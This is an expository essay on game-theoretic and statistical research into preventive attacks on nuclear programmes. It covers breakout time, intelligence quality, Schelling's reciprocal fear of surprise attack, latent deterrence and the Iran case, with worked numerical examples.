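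Critics have doubted both the mechanism and its main application. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) questions whether governments randomise in this way, although the mechanism requires only that each side finds the other unpredictable. Debs and Monteiro applied their model to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the political scientist David Lake objected that the Bush administration was certain rather than unsure that Iraq was developing such weapons.

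Jelnov and colleagues (2017), in the journal *Games and Economic Behavior*, add another kind of uncertainty. In their model, intelligence can miss a bomb or report one that does not exist, and the declining state does not know how much the suspected state would lose by opening its facilities to inspectors. A refusal to allow inspections is therefore hard to interpret, because a state with no bomb may also have secrets to protect.

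### Why a rival waits

Debs and Monteiro's main uncertainty is whether a programme exists. In many nuclear disputes everybody knows that it does, and the argument is about how far it has got. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, built a model for that situation. Each round runs as follows:

1. The declining state either attacks, which ends the game, or offers a division of the prize.
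2. The rising state accepts the offer or goes to war.
3. If there is peace, the rising state decides whether to work on the weapon.
4. Chance determines whether it makes progress. It has to clear two technical hurdles, which might be enriching uranium and building a working device.
5. The declining state either receives a report on how far the programme has got or learns nothing.

Once the rising state clears both hurdles, everyone finds out at once, power shifts, and the other state loses its chance to attack. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the rising state always works on the weapon because it gains nothing by holding back.

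The first case is a programme that is known to have cleared the first hurdle. If the declining state attacks, it gets 0.7 a round for ever. If it waits, it can take the entire prize this round, a gain of 0.3, because a state that expects to have a weapon soon will accept a terrible bargain rather than fight a war it would probably lose. But if the weapon arrives in the meantime, the declining state gets 0.4 a round instead of 0.7, a loss of 0.3 in every later round. The later rounds together weigh nine times as much as the present one, so waiting is better as long as the chance of the weapon arriving this round is below one in nine.

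If the weapon has a one in nine chance of arriving each round, the expected wait is nine rounds. In the original example the weapon was certain to arrive next round, so the declining state had to strike at once or not at all. When a later strike will probably still be possible, the declining state can postpone the losses of war and may avoid them altogether. This delay is worth less when the expected time to the weapon is shorter.

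The general condition for attacking in Coe's version of the model, which he wrote with Bas, is

$$p - c_A + \frac{\delta\lambda}{1-\delta}(p - p_n) > 1 + \frac{\delta\lambda}{1-\delta}(c_A + c_B)$$

where *p* and *pₙ* are the declining state's chances of winning before and after the weapon, *c* is each side's war cost, *δ* is the discount factor and *λ* is the chance that the programme clears the last hurdle this round. A faster programme makes attack more attractive only if the shift in power is larger than the two war costs combined. In the example it is, at 0.5 against 0.2.

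### Surprise weapons and mistaken attacks

The declining state usually does not know which hurdle the programme has reached. Suppose the rising state has a 20 per cent chance of clearing the first hurdle in any round and, once past it, a 30 per cent chance of clearing the second. It also has a 6 per cent chance of clearing both in a single round.

Each round without news makes the declining state more suspicious. It should put the chance that the programme has passed the first hurdle at 15 per cent after one such round, 25 per cent after two and 32 per cent after three. With these numbers the estimate never goes above 58 per cent, because the absence of a bomb is also evidence that the programme is still stuck at the first hurdle. If the first hurdle were the easier one, the estimate would keep rising towards 100 per cent.

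The chance that a weapon arrives in the next round rises from 6 per cent at the start to 12 per cent after two rounds without a report, just above one in nine. If no reports were possible, the declining state would attack at that point. If it has a 30 per cent chance of a report each round, it waits one more round, because good news would let it put off the war again, and attacks if that round also passes without a report.

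The table shows how the game ends for different qualities of intelligence, with all the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance of a report each round | Silent rounds before attack | Weapon acquired | War after a report of progress | War on suspicion, programme advanced | War on suspicion, programme not advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 16% | 4% | 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 3 | 31% | 22% | 15% | 32% |
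| 50% | 4 | 41% | 48% | 4% | 7% |
| 100% | Never silent | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Every weapon in the third column is a surprise, since the declining state would have attacked if it had known that the programme was past the first hurdle. Even with perfect reports, there is a 30 per cent chance of a surprise weapon, because the rising state may clear both hurdles between two reports.

The last column contains what Bas and Coe call mistaken wars. The target was trying to build a bomb, but it was further from success than the declining state feared, so waiting would have been better. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a mistaken war is an attack on a state that was not trying to build one. Both kinds of attack are rational given what the attacker knew.

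In the table, better intelligence sharply reduces mistaken wars, but it also makes a surprise weapon more likely until the reports become very good. The declining state waits longer when it expects news, and the programme may succeed while it waits. Coe found the same pattern in simulations where intelligence was initially poor. He thought the United States would get definitive information on a programme's stage between once a decade and once every two years, which matches the first three rows if a round is a year.

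Slowing a programme down can also backfire. Suppose sabotage cuts the chance of clearing the last hurdle from 30 to 10 per cent a round. That is below one in nine, so the declining state would no longer attack even if it knew that the programme had cleared the first hurdle. Within the model, war was probable before the sabotage, but now the rising state is certain to get its weapon eventually unless there is a deal. The delay may still be valuable, and other things may change in the meantime. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* reaches the same conclusion about policies that delay programmes or improve monitoring, and reports evidence from past programmes that fits the waiting pattern.

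### When a deal can replace the war

Both sides would gain from an agreement that stopped the programme, as long as the rising state complied. If the programme is known to be past the first hurdle, the most generous deal the declining state would prefer to war gives the rising state 0.3 a round. The rising state gets 0.6 if it cheats and succeeds, but only 0.1 if inspectors catch it first, because the declining state then attacks.

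When the rising state has a 30 per cent chance of finishing the weapon in a round, the deal holds if inspectors would catch cheating at least 64 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, no deal holds even under perfect inspection, because the rising state is too likely to finish before anyone can act on what the inspectors find. Below one in nine, the declining state's threat of war is not credible, so it cannot enforce a deal. Agreements are possible only between these extremes, so a very short time to a weapon both strengthens the case for attack and removes the main alternative.

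In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that nonproliferation deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, although they are backed by the threat of immediate conflict. A state that expects a generous offer later has a reason to refuse an early one and keep building.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The models' most questionable assumption for nuclear programmes is that the winner of a war takes everything for ever. An air strike may miss hidden equipment or only delay the programme. Suppose a strike that fails to end the programme leaves the declining state with 0.3 a round, which is the 0.4 it would have got from an armed opponent minus its war cost. In the original example, attacking then beats the peaceful offer of 0.46 only if the strike has more than a 40 per cent chance of success. If the strike is certain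 to work but only for a time, the delay must last at least five rounds for attacking to be the better choice.

A raid that takes few resources and carries little risk could be worthwhile even if it achieved less than a war. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe argue that limited strikes would happen for the same reasons as full wars and that the choice between them would depend on cost-effectiveness. They seem right about the motive, but a state that can repeat a raid with so little effort and risk has much less reason to treat any one moment as its last chance, so the models probably overstate the pressure on it to attack.

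The models also treat the costs of war as known. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists escalation, international condemnation and civilian deaths among these costs, and nobody can estimate them well in advance. The results are sensitive to these costs. If the declining state's cost is 0.2 instead of 0.1, it waits until the chance of a weapon in the coming round reaches 22 per cent, twice the earlier threshold. At 0.4 it never attacks. A rising state that overestimates its rival's costs could therefore push ahead, believing it was safe from attack. Asking the rival would not help much because, as Fearon points out, leaders have good reasons to exaggerate their willingness to fight.

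Models that treat each state as a single decision-maker miss another cause of war. Powell describes conflicts that result from struggles between factions inside a country and would not occur if the country acted as one. For instance, a government might reject a settlement that was good for the nation because it would strengthen the government's opponents at home. The decision then depends on the cost of war to the people in power, which could be higher or lower than the cost to everyone else.

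Even with good estimates of every quantity, nobody could use these models to predict a particular war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that whether war breaks out in a given case partly depends on chance. Bas and Coe include this element of chance in their model, so one pair of states can go to war while, in an identical pair, one state acquires the bomb by surprise.

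Their assumption that everyone learns of the weapon at once, and that an attack remains possible until then, matters more for breakout time because it sets the attacker's deadline at the moment the weapon is finished. If a state can move its uranium somewhere bombs cannot reach, or finish the weapon in secret, the last useful moment to strike comes earlier, and the declining state has less time to wait for more information.

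## Formal models: why the deadline moves earlier than the bomb

A strike takes time to organise, so a rival's last chance to stop a weapon comes before the weapon exists. In *Iran on the Nuclear Brink* (2022), Brewer distinguishes how long Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb, how long inspectors or intelligence agencies would need to notice, and how long other governments would need to respond. A rival can wait for a breakout to begin and still stop it only if production takes longer than detection and response together.

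Brewer thought Iran had used up that margin by mid-2022. American officials then estimated that Iran could produce the material for a bomb within weeks, and some outside experts estimated about ten days. Inspectors visited the enrichment plants roughly once a week, so Iran could start just after a visit or find an excuse to delay the next one. The American bombers that carry the largest bunker-busting bomb fly from Missouri and might need more than 30 hours to arrive. Before they left, commanders might also have to find refuelling aircraft, plan attacks on Iran's air defences and prepare for retaliation. Robert Malley, the US envoy for Iran, warned that Iran might be able to produce the material "before we could know it, let alone stop it".

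### Counting back from the bomb

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any country. Suppose a rival needs four weeks to detect a dash for the bomb and four more to decide and strike, and wants another four as a safety margin. If the state needs more than twelve weeks from the start of its dash to finish a bomb, including weaponisation, the rival can wait for the dash and still stop it. If the state needs less time, the rival must either strike before it sees a dash or accept that it may be too late.

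The rival therefore has good reason to estimate how soon a state could be three months from a bomb, as well as how soon it could have one. The order of states can differ between the two measures. One state might be six months from a bomb, with every machine under inspection and no quicker route. Another might be a year away at its present pace but able to reach the three-month point in two months through a hidden plant. The second state may be the more urgent problem, even though it looks further from a bomb.

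Suppose the rival would need three months to notice and respond to a move to the hidden plant, but the state can finish the move in two. If the rival waits for evidence, it cannot stop the state from reaching the twelve-week point. The deadline for stopping it has already passed, even though the bomb still looks a year away.

The same reasoning then applies to the hidden plant, and to whatever came before it. In this table a month is four weeks.

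| What the rival wants to prevent | The state's move | Time the move takes | Time the rival needs to notice and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished bomb | Dash from the twelve-week point | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Reaching the twelve-week point | Enrich at a hidden plant | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| A hidden plant ready to run | Build it with centrifuges from an unwatched workshop | 30 weeks | 40 weeks |
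| An unwatched workshop | Shut the inspectors out | 1 day | 12 weeks |

In the last row, the rival would have to attack while inspectors still had full access, because the state could end that access in a day.

Adding one response time to another makes sense only if, when the state crosses the earlier line, the rival loses something it cannot recover. In the example, the hidden route to a finished bomb takes five months: two to reach the twelve-week point and three to complete the weapon. A rival that responds within three months strikes two months before the bomb is ready, which is too late to keep the state from the twelve-week point but still in time to stop the bomb.

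That can happen if the state uses the time to move its uranium somewhere the rival cannot find or hit. It can also happen if the state stays at the twelve-week point for years, because the rival must then keep its detection and forces ready the whole time, while the state can choose when to act. Eisenstadt (2023) warns in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* that intelligence sources may be lost and that crises elsewhere may occupy American forces. If the rival has neither worry, it should compare one response time with the time the whole hidden route takes, and in the example it can still wait.

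Eisenstadt counts breakout as starting earlier than other analysts usually do. They reserve the word for activities related to making a bomb, which he regards as late signs of a state's intentions. He extends it to ambiguous acts such as moving highly enriched uranium to sites without inspectors, because waiting for clearer evidence may leave no time to respond. He also describes "creep-out", in which a state slowly adds material at inspected plants. Such a state could pass a rival's deadline without appearing to rush for a bomb.

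However, he did not apply the same reasoning to every earlier stage. He wanted Washington to threaten force over the production of weapons-grade material, but to use only other forms of pressure against Iran's existing stockpile of less enriched uranium.

### What stops the repetition

Faster detection is the most direct remedy. If the rival in the example could notice and answer a move to the hidden plant in seven weeks instead of twelve, it would act in time and have no reason to worry about the workshop. Brewer proposed daily inspections and automatic monitors that measure enrichment levels between visits. He also wanted senior American officials to rehearse the decision, since time lost in meetings delays a response as much as time lost in detection.

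The risk of detection may also affect how often states attempt covert breakout. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a simulation in which states try more often once they judge that risk to be low enough. The simulation assumes this behaviour, so it is not evidence that real states behave this way. It also assumes that the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent.

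Early strikes are more often unnecessary, because most states that take the early steps towards a bomb never build one. Suppose that launching a strike does a rival 10 units of harm and that a hostile bomb does it 40. An early strike works 90 per cent of the time and a later one 80 per cent, but half the states at the early stage will go no further, and the rival does not know which ones.

An early strike brings a loss of 10 and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a bomb, which adds 2, for a total of 12. Waiting brings no loss if the state stops. If it goes on, the rival loses 10 from the later strike and 8 from a 20 per cent chance of a bomb, for a total of 18. The state is equally likely to stop or go on, so the average loss from waiting is 9. Striking early is better only if the later strike would work less than 65 per cent of the time, counting any case where the rival misses the state's move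 as a failure.

If only a quarter of the states would go on to build a bomb, an early strike brings a loss of 11, which is worse than the average loss of 10 from never attacking.

Striking early gains little in this example because it raises the strike's chance of success by only ten percentage points. The gain could be even smaller in practice, because a young programme has few machines to destroy and an attack may convince a hesitant government that it needs the bomb. With each month it waits, the rival also learns a little more about whether the state is continuing its programme.

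These considerations help explain why the rival in Bas and Coe's model waits until a weapon seems imminent. But "imminent" means within the next round, and Coe takes a round to last between three months and a year. He doubted that the United States could consider its options, deploy forces and attack in less than a few months for a limited campaign, or less than about a year for an invasion. A rival that attacks because the weapon might arrive in the next round is therefore acting well ahead of it.

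The model also assumes that strikes keep working until the weapon is finished. In the earlier worked example of Bas and Coe's model, which has different payoffs from the strike example above, the rival waits while the chance of a weapon in the coming round is below one in nine. If that chance is only 5 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the state will put its programme out of reach and finish the weapon soon afterwards, the rival has reason to attack. It still weighs the value of waiting, but against the risk that the programme moves out of reach, which happens before the weapon is finished.

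### Schelling's reciprocal fear

So far only the rival has faced a deadline, but the state it threatens may face one too. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed what happens when both sides fear being too late.

Schelling starts with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder knows this, which gives him a reason to shoot, and the burglar knows that too. Schelling wanted to know whether this reasoning could lead two rational people to shoot when neither had wanted to.

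In his simplest model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. If that chance is 20 per cent for the other side, restraint is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At 60 per cent, restraint is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2. Attacking is worth more than restraint whenever the chance is above 50 per cent.

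In this model, fear does not escalate, because each side's guesses about the other's guesses do not change the outcome. Below 50 per cent, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defence, so neither has anything further to fear. Above 50 per cent, at least one side has reason to attack at once, and the other, knowing this, attacks as well.

Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the two sides moved in turn. If the other side has a 10 per cent chance of attacking irrationally on each turn, the danger over six turns is 47 per cent, and restraint is still better. Over seven turns it is 52 per cent, and whoever moves first attacks immediately. Here the deadline does move back to the present, but only because the accumulated danger is enough to justify an attack by itself.

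Each side's fear increases the other's when both rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack can require less evidence before it treats a warning as real. It will then miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to the other side, which then lowers its own standard of evidence.

Suppose each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds 0.6 of a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Each side's chance rises to 8 per cent, then 9.8, and settles at 12.5. If each adds 0.9 of a point instead, the chance settles at 50 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, it does not settle. This can happen even if both sides are rational, and both would be safer if they could agree to demand more evidence before attacking. But the agreement would be hard to enforce,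 since neither could see what standard the other would apply in an emergency.

A state without a bomb may still lose by moving second, even though it cannot launch a nuclear surprise attack. If it expects an air strike, it can hide its uranium, rush to build a weapon, or attack the rival's forces with conventional missiles. Hiding the uranium fits Schelling's payoffs quite well. The state would rather leave the uranium under inspection and avoid a crisis, and the rival would rather not attack. But the state does worst if the rival strikes before the uranium has been moved, and the rival does worst if the state hides it first.

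Moving uranium to protect it also looks the same from outside as moving it to make a bomb, so each side may mistake the other's precaution for the move it fears. Brewer warned that even an accidental delay in admitting inspectors could lead to a miscalculation, and that American military preparations could trigger the dash they were meant to prevent.

Reciprocal fear fits a dash for a bomb less well than it fits a gunshot, because a dash takes days or months rather than an instant. If the rival can detect the dash and strike before it ends, the state gains nothing by going first and provokes the attack it feared. The reciprocal fear applies only when the state can dash faster than the rival can respond. A state that has already dispersed its uranium, or that cannot move it, also has less reason to act early.

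The state has a separate reason to hurry if an attack would disable its conventional missiles. The blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle argues that Israel's opening strike in June 2025 destroyed Iran's ability to coordinate large missile salvos. Iran could have launched one such salvo if it had fired first. But the salvo could not have removed Israel's ability to retaliate, so the temptation to strike first was much weaker than the one Schelling had in mind.

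Schelling's remedies apply to nuclear breakout better than his gunfight analogy does. He argued that a side could benefit from visibly reducing its own ability to achieve surprise, or even from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Brewer's similar advice to Washington included a direct line to Tehran and a willingness to hold back some military preparations if Iran chose restraint and openness. But Brewer also wanted bombers and other forces closer to Iran to shorten the American response time. That would let the United States wait longer, but it would also shorten the period in which Iran could be sure that no attack was coming.

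### The zone of immunity

Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, used a different deadline, the point after which nobody could do anything practical about Iran's programme. In late 2011 he told CNN that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading the programme over more sites with more hidden elements. The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* quotes his estimate that the deadline was "probably three quarters" of a year away.

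Iran could enter the zone without an order to build a weapon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Would We Know If Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?*, Barak accepted that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not given one. He thought Khamenei first wanted to accumulate enough uranium, centrifuges and better-protected sites that Israel might no longer be able to carry out a "surgical operation". The Washington Institute, an American think tank, inferred that the military option could expire whether or not Iran was able to build a weapon in the coming years.

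On this view, a state could stop enriching and still bring the deadline closer by burying its facilities deeper. The deadline would also come sooner for Israel than for the United States, because Israel had no bomb as powerful against buried targets as the American one. An Israeli government that waited past its deadline would have to trust the United States to act later.

In *What is the zone of immunity?*, a 2012 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Shashank Joshi found the idea too vague to set a deadline. Barak had spoken of the point after which an attack could no longer derail the programme. If derailing it meant ending it permanently, Iran was already immune, since the top American military officer thought an Israeli attack would probably only delay the programme. If it meant delay, Barak needed to say how much. His own test for a strike, which Ronen Bergman reported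 in *Will Israel Attack Iran?*, required "a major delay" of unspecified length.

Joshi also asked why the zone should be getting closer. The enrichment plant at Fordow lay an estimated 80 metres underground, and he found almost no evidence that Iran was making it harder to destroy. But Iran had more centrifuges and more uranium than before. A larger programme might have more left after an attack, or a shorter breakout time might let Iran finish and remove the material before anybody attacked.

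He doubted both in 2012. An attacker would probably need to destroy nearly everything at Fordow, so another thousand centrifuges would make little difference. Iran also still needed months to break out, while inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice. He concluded that the zone of immunity was mainly a rhetorical device, meant partly to persuade Israel's allies to tighten sanctions. Barak's three quarters of a year passed without an Israeli attack, which is consistent with that reading.

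But Joshi conceded that Iran would be in the zone if it could break out faster than others could detect and respond. Ten years later, by Brewer's account, Iran had come close to meeting that condition. Joshi also foresaw that, if the breakout time was short enough, even a small loss of outside visibility could trigger preventive strikes. Expelling inspectors could then become the deadline, as in the last row of the table.

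### The one-year margin in the 2015 deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal tried to keep Iran far from any such deadline. They allowed it to enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges and to keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. At 0.8 SWU each, those machines could do about 4,050 SWU a year. Producing 25 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 4,820 SWU, or about fourteen months. Using the permitted stock as well cuts the work to about 3,940 SWU, or just under a year. Real plants enrich more slowly than the formula implies, so the official breakout estimate of at least a year was reasonable. Before the deal, the estimate had been two to three months.

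With the illustrative twelve-week response time, a one-year breakout leaves a government about forty weeks to try the options it prefers to bombing. A strike alone would need much less than a year. Gary Samore, a former White House adviser on nuclear weapons, said a year's notice would be "more than enough time to destroy the facility", according to Iran Watch's *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*.

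Critics thought governments would waste much of the year. In Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, Michael Hayden, Olli Heinonen and Ray Takeyh argued that American agencies might take months to confirm a violation before anyone could present the president with a case for action. Mosaic's *Iran Negotiations Will Fail Even If They Succeed* (2014) quotes the Israeli analyst Emily Landau, who expected disputes over interpretation and political obstacles at every stage. If detection and confirmation took six months instead of four weeks, the response time would rise from 12 to 34 weeks. A year would still be enough for a strike, but it would leave only 18 weeks for diplomacy.

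Breakout might also have taken less than the estimated year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the estimate assumed Iran would add no centrifuges during a breakout. Iran had more than 19,000 installed, and the White House proposed to disconnect and remove the surplus machines without destroying them. If Iran reconnected 5,000 of them after ten weeks, the breakout in the example would take about 30 weeks instead of 51.

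A 34-week response would leave no margin against a 30-week breakout, but the two are unlikely to coincide. A government that takes thousands of centrifuges out of monitored storage gives its rivals unusually clear evidence, and they should not need six months to confirm it.

The same margin could not protect against covert breakout, because limits on declared centrifuges do not determine how fast a hidden plant would work, so the deal relied on inspections instead. President Obama also acknowledged that breakout time would shrink again as restrictions expired (Michigan Public, 2015). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated breakout time at about ten weeks from the thirteenth year and less than three weeks in the sixteenth. A rival that needed twelve weeks to respond could therefore see, when the deal was signed, roughly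 when it would lose its margin even if Iran never cheated.

The margin disappeared much sooner, after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed its limits. By November 2022, Iran could produce the material for a bomb in less than seven days, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Iranian Nuclear Crisis*. Brewer estimated in 2022 that going back to the deal would bring breakout time to about six months, rather than the full year. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran would also keep what it had learned from enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

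## Statistical studies: does being near a weapon deter attack or invite it?

In the formal models, a state has no protection until it finishes its weapon, but if latent deterrence works, the state is protected earlier. Researchers have tested both views against the historical record from the 1940s onward and found evidence for each, partly because they define being near a weapon differently.

### How a state might deter attack without a bomb

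In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, but not if other countries kept the peace. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, which gave the threat some credibility. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, treats this as an attempt at latent deterrence, which he thinks can work through three mechanisms.

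Kukoč was attempting deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens to punish an attack by building a bomb, leaving its rival to live with a nuclear-armed enemy. In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to build a bomb during the war and then use it. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could make a crude device within a year, so a country that started a long war with Japan might end up in a nuclear war.

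Deterrence by doubt depends on the rival's fear that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a nuclear device on his troops. Iraq had begun a crash programme and hoped to have its first weapon by April. The coalition attacked in February anyway, so such doubts do not always deter a rival.

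Fuhrmann accepts that deterring this way is harder than deterring with a finished weapon. The delay gives an attacker time to destroy the programme or win the war, and leaders tend to care less about consequences that are years away. Building a bomb is expensive for the state and may bring sanctions, so a rival may not believe the threat. The threat may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

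He argues that a state can reduce these problems if it meets three conditions. First, it must have plants that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and its rivals must know about them. Second, the stakes must be high, since nobody would expect Japan to build a bomb because Russian military aircraft briefly entered its airspace, as they did in January 2006. Third, the state must show restraint, which means persuading rivals that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. It can do this by accepting inspections and by not working on explosives or preparing a test site.

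A state plainly racing for a bomb cannot deter by threatening to build one, because its rivals expect the bomb whatever they do. Fuhrmann thinks it might still deter by delayed attack or by doubt, but with a greater risk of provoking a preventive strike.

In this theory, breakout time matters only if rivals notice it. Fuhrmann compares Belgium and Argentina in the early 1980s. Both could have built a bomb in about the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. But only Argentina had an active programme to produce fissile material and made other governments think about the possibility of a bomb.

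Rivals who notice such a programme may also consider bombing it. Fuhrmann argues that enrichment technology makes a strike less attractive, because a country that has mastered it usually has many sites, may have secret ones, and can move its centrifuges. Brazil's nine fuel-cycle facilities, for instance, are in four states. Attackers also fear spreading radioactive material, so they have tended to strike before a site starts operating. That fear deters strikes on reactors more than strikes on enrichment plants, and it did not stop Israel and the United States from bombing working enrichment plants in Iran in 2025.

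### Why the same capability might invite attack

Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons promoted peace, but he did not believe that the ability to build them would. He expected latent states to rush to arm before their rivals could. Fuhrmann credits Vipin Narang with a related objection, that the delay before a latent state can retaliate gives its rival a chance to stop it from ever getting a weapon. A state with a finished and well-hidden arsenal does not have this weakness.

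Tristan Volpe, in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), argues that a middle range of latency is best for extracting concessions, because a state with too little technology cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb and one with too much cannot credibly promise not to. Volpe studied coercion, which usually aims to make a rival do something rather than refrain from attacking, but deterrence by proliferation needs the same combination of threat and promise.

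A rival should be deterred by the difference between the chance of a bomb if it attacks and the chance if it does not.

| State's programme | Chance of a bomb if attacked | Chance of a bomb if left alone | Effect of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | 10% | 5% | +5 points |
| Intermediate | 60% | 15% | +45 points |
| Advanced | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Advanced, with believable restraint | 90% | 30% | +60 points |
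| Advanced, but easy to destroy | 40% | 80% | −40 points |

The first three rows reproduce Volpe's middle range. The fourth gives Fuhrmann's reply that an advanced state can still reassure its rivals through treaties and by avoiding work on the weapon itself. The last row shows the situation that worries Waltz and Narang, in which an attack makes a bomb less likely, so the programme invites attack.

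The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a rival would believe a promise of restraint from a state that could break it within days, and whether a strike would work. A short breakout time makes the promise harder to believe. Its effect on a strike's chances of success is less certain. A large programme may be harder to destroy, and the rival has less time to try again if it misses something.

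### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009; journal version 2010) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. Its data cover attacks and serious consideration of attack from 1941 to 2000. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted consideration as serious if leaders authorised a strike that never took place, asked another government to join one, or argued for one in private. They found eighteen such cases.

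States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a nuclear programme when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that how threatened a state feels by its rival's bomb largely determines whether it attacks. They found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back.

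That last result is hard to reconcile with individual cases. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, reports that India decided against bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation. The United States spared Chinese and North Korean plants partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Both findings could be true, because the states most able to retaliate may also be the ones whose bombs rivals fear most. Fear of retaliation and fear of the bomb could then cancel out in the statistics even if leaders weigh both.

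The small number of targets is a more serious problem. Attackers had struck the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times by 2007, but the programmes belonged to only four countries: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. All four were autocratic, as Fuhrmann's theory predicts. They also had powerful or determined enemies, and most of the attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Four programmes are too few to show which of these features mattered.

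The three main factors change little from year to year. Iraq was an autocracy and had a history of war with Israel long before 1981, so these facts help explain why Israel might attack Iraq's programme but not why it chose that year, which breakout time is supposed to explain.

### Latency and military disputes

A state that fears a rival will soon have a bomb can attack the nuclear programme, or it can use force to settle another quarrel, such as a border dispute, while it still has the advantage. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, tested for this wider effect by comparing nuclear weapons programmes with the outbreak of military conflict between 1945 and 2001. The closer a state came to a weapon, the greater its risk of attack, especially over territory.

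The risk of attack dropped sharply once the state had the weapon. But it did not drop below the risk for countries that had never sought one, probably because states that seek nuclear weapons tend to already have more dangerous enemies. Dangerous enemies alone would not explain why the risk rises as a programme advances, but a worsening rivalry might, since it could lead a state to speed up its programme and its rival to attack for reasons unrelated to the programme.

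In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach studied nuclear technology instead of weapons programmes. They compiled a list of enrichment and plutonium separation plants around the world from 1939 to 2012. The count of 31 countries that Herzog cites comes from this list. Countries with such plants were targets of military disputes less often than comparable countries without them.

Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark weighed the burdens of latency against its benefits and were more skeptical. They concluded in 2017 that latency "by itself provides few security benefits", as Fuhrmann quotes them, and that it does not generally work as a substitute for an arsenal. The second conclusion is compatible with a small benefit, since latency could deter much less than a bomb does but still more than having no nuclear technology at all. That smaller difference would matter to a state deciding whether to build an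 enrichment plant.

Fuhrmann criticises both studies, including his own, for looking for a single answer. If latency protects restrained states but endangers those racing for a bomb, an average over all of them can hide both effects. Suppose 25 countries each face a 4 per cent annual risk of attack before they acquire enrichment plants. Afterwards the risk falls to 2 per cent for the 20 restrained countries and rises to 12 per cent for the five racing for a bomb. The average is still 4 per cent, so a study that pooled all the countries would find no effect from latency.

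He also doubts that either study establishes cause and effect. Japan and Germany, for instance, have advanced nuclear technology and an alliance with the United States, and the alliance may be the main reason nobody attacks them. Researchers can compare a country with itself before and after it acquires the technology, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same. But this comparison can also mislead, because countries often acquire the technology in response to changes in their situation.

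### Does a programme's progress predict attack?

In their 2016 article, Bas and Coe tested their prediction that a rival will tolerate a nuclear programme until success looks close. They judged how close a state was by American intelligence estimates rather than by the technology it had. They classed a programme as near success if the most likely range in the estimate began within four years.

They took most of these estimates from a study by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, and the record of attacks from Fuhrmann and Kreps. Their appendix describes several changes they then made. They added the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. They removed the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, because the purpose was to punish Iraq and the nuclear sites were already inactive. When a programme had to start again, they counted the new attempt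 as a separate episode, so Iraq has one episode ending with Israel's attack in 1981 and another ending with the Gulf War.

According to Chicago Policy Review, the test covered 219 peacetime cases. States attacked in about 6 per cent of the cases where a weapon seemed near and in 1.9 per cent of those where it seemed further off. They were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a weapon seemed near.

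The two results suggest that an estimate that a bomb is near leads states to consider an attack much more often than to launch one. One reason may be that a programme close to success is harder to destroy. Leaders may also recognise the likely drawbacks of a strike only when they study it closely.

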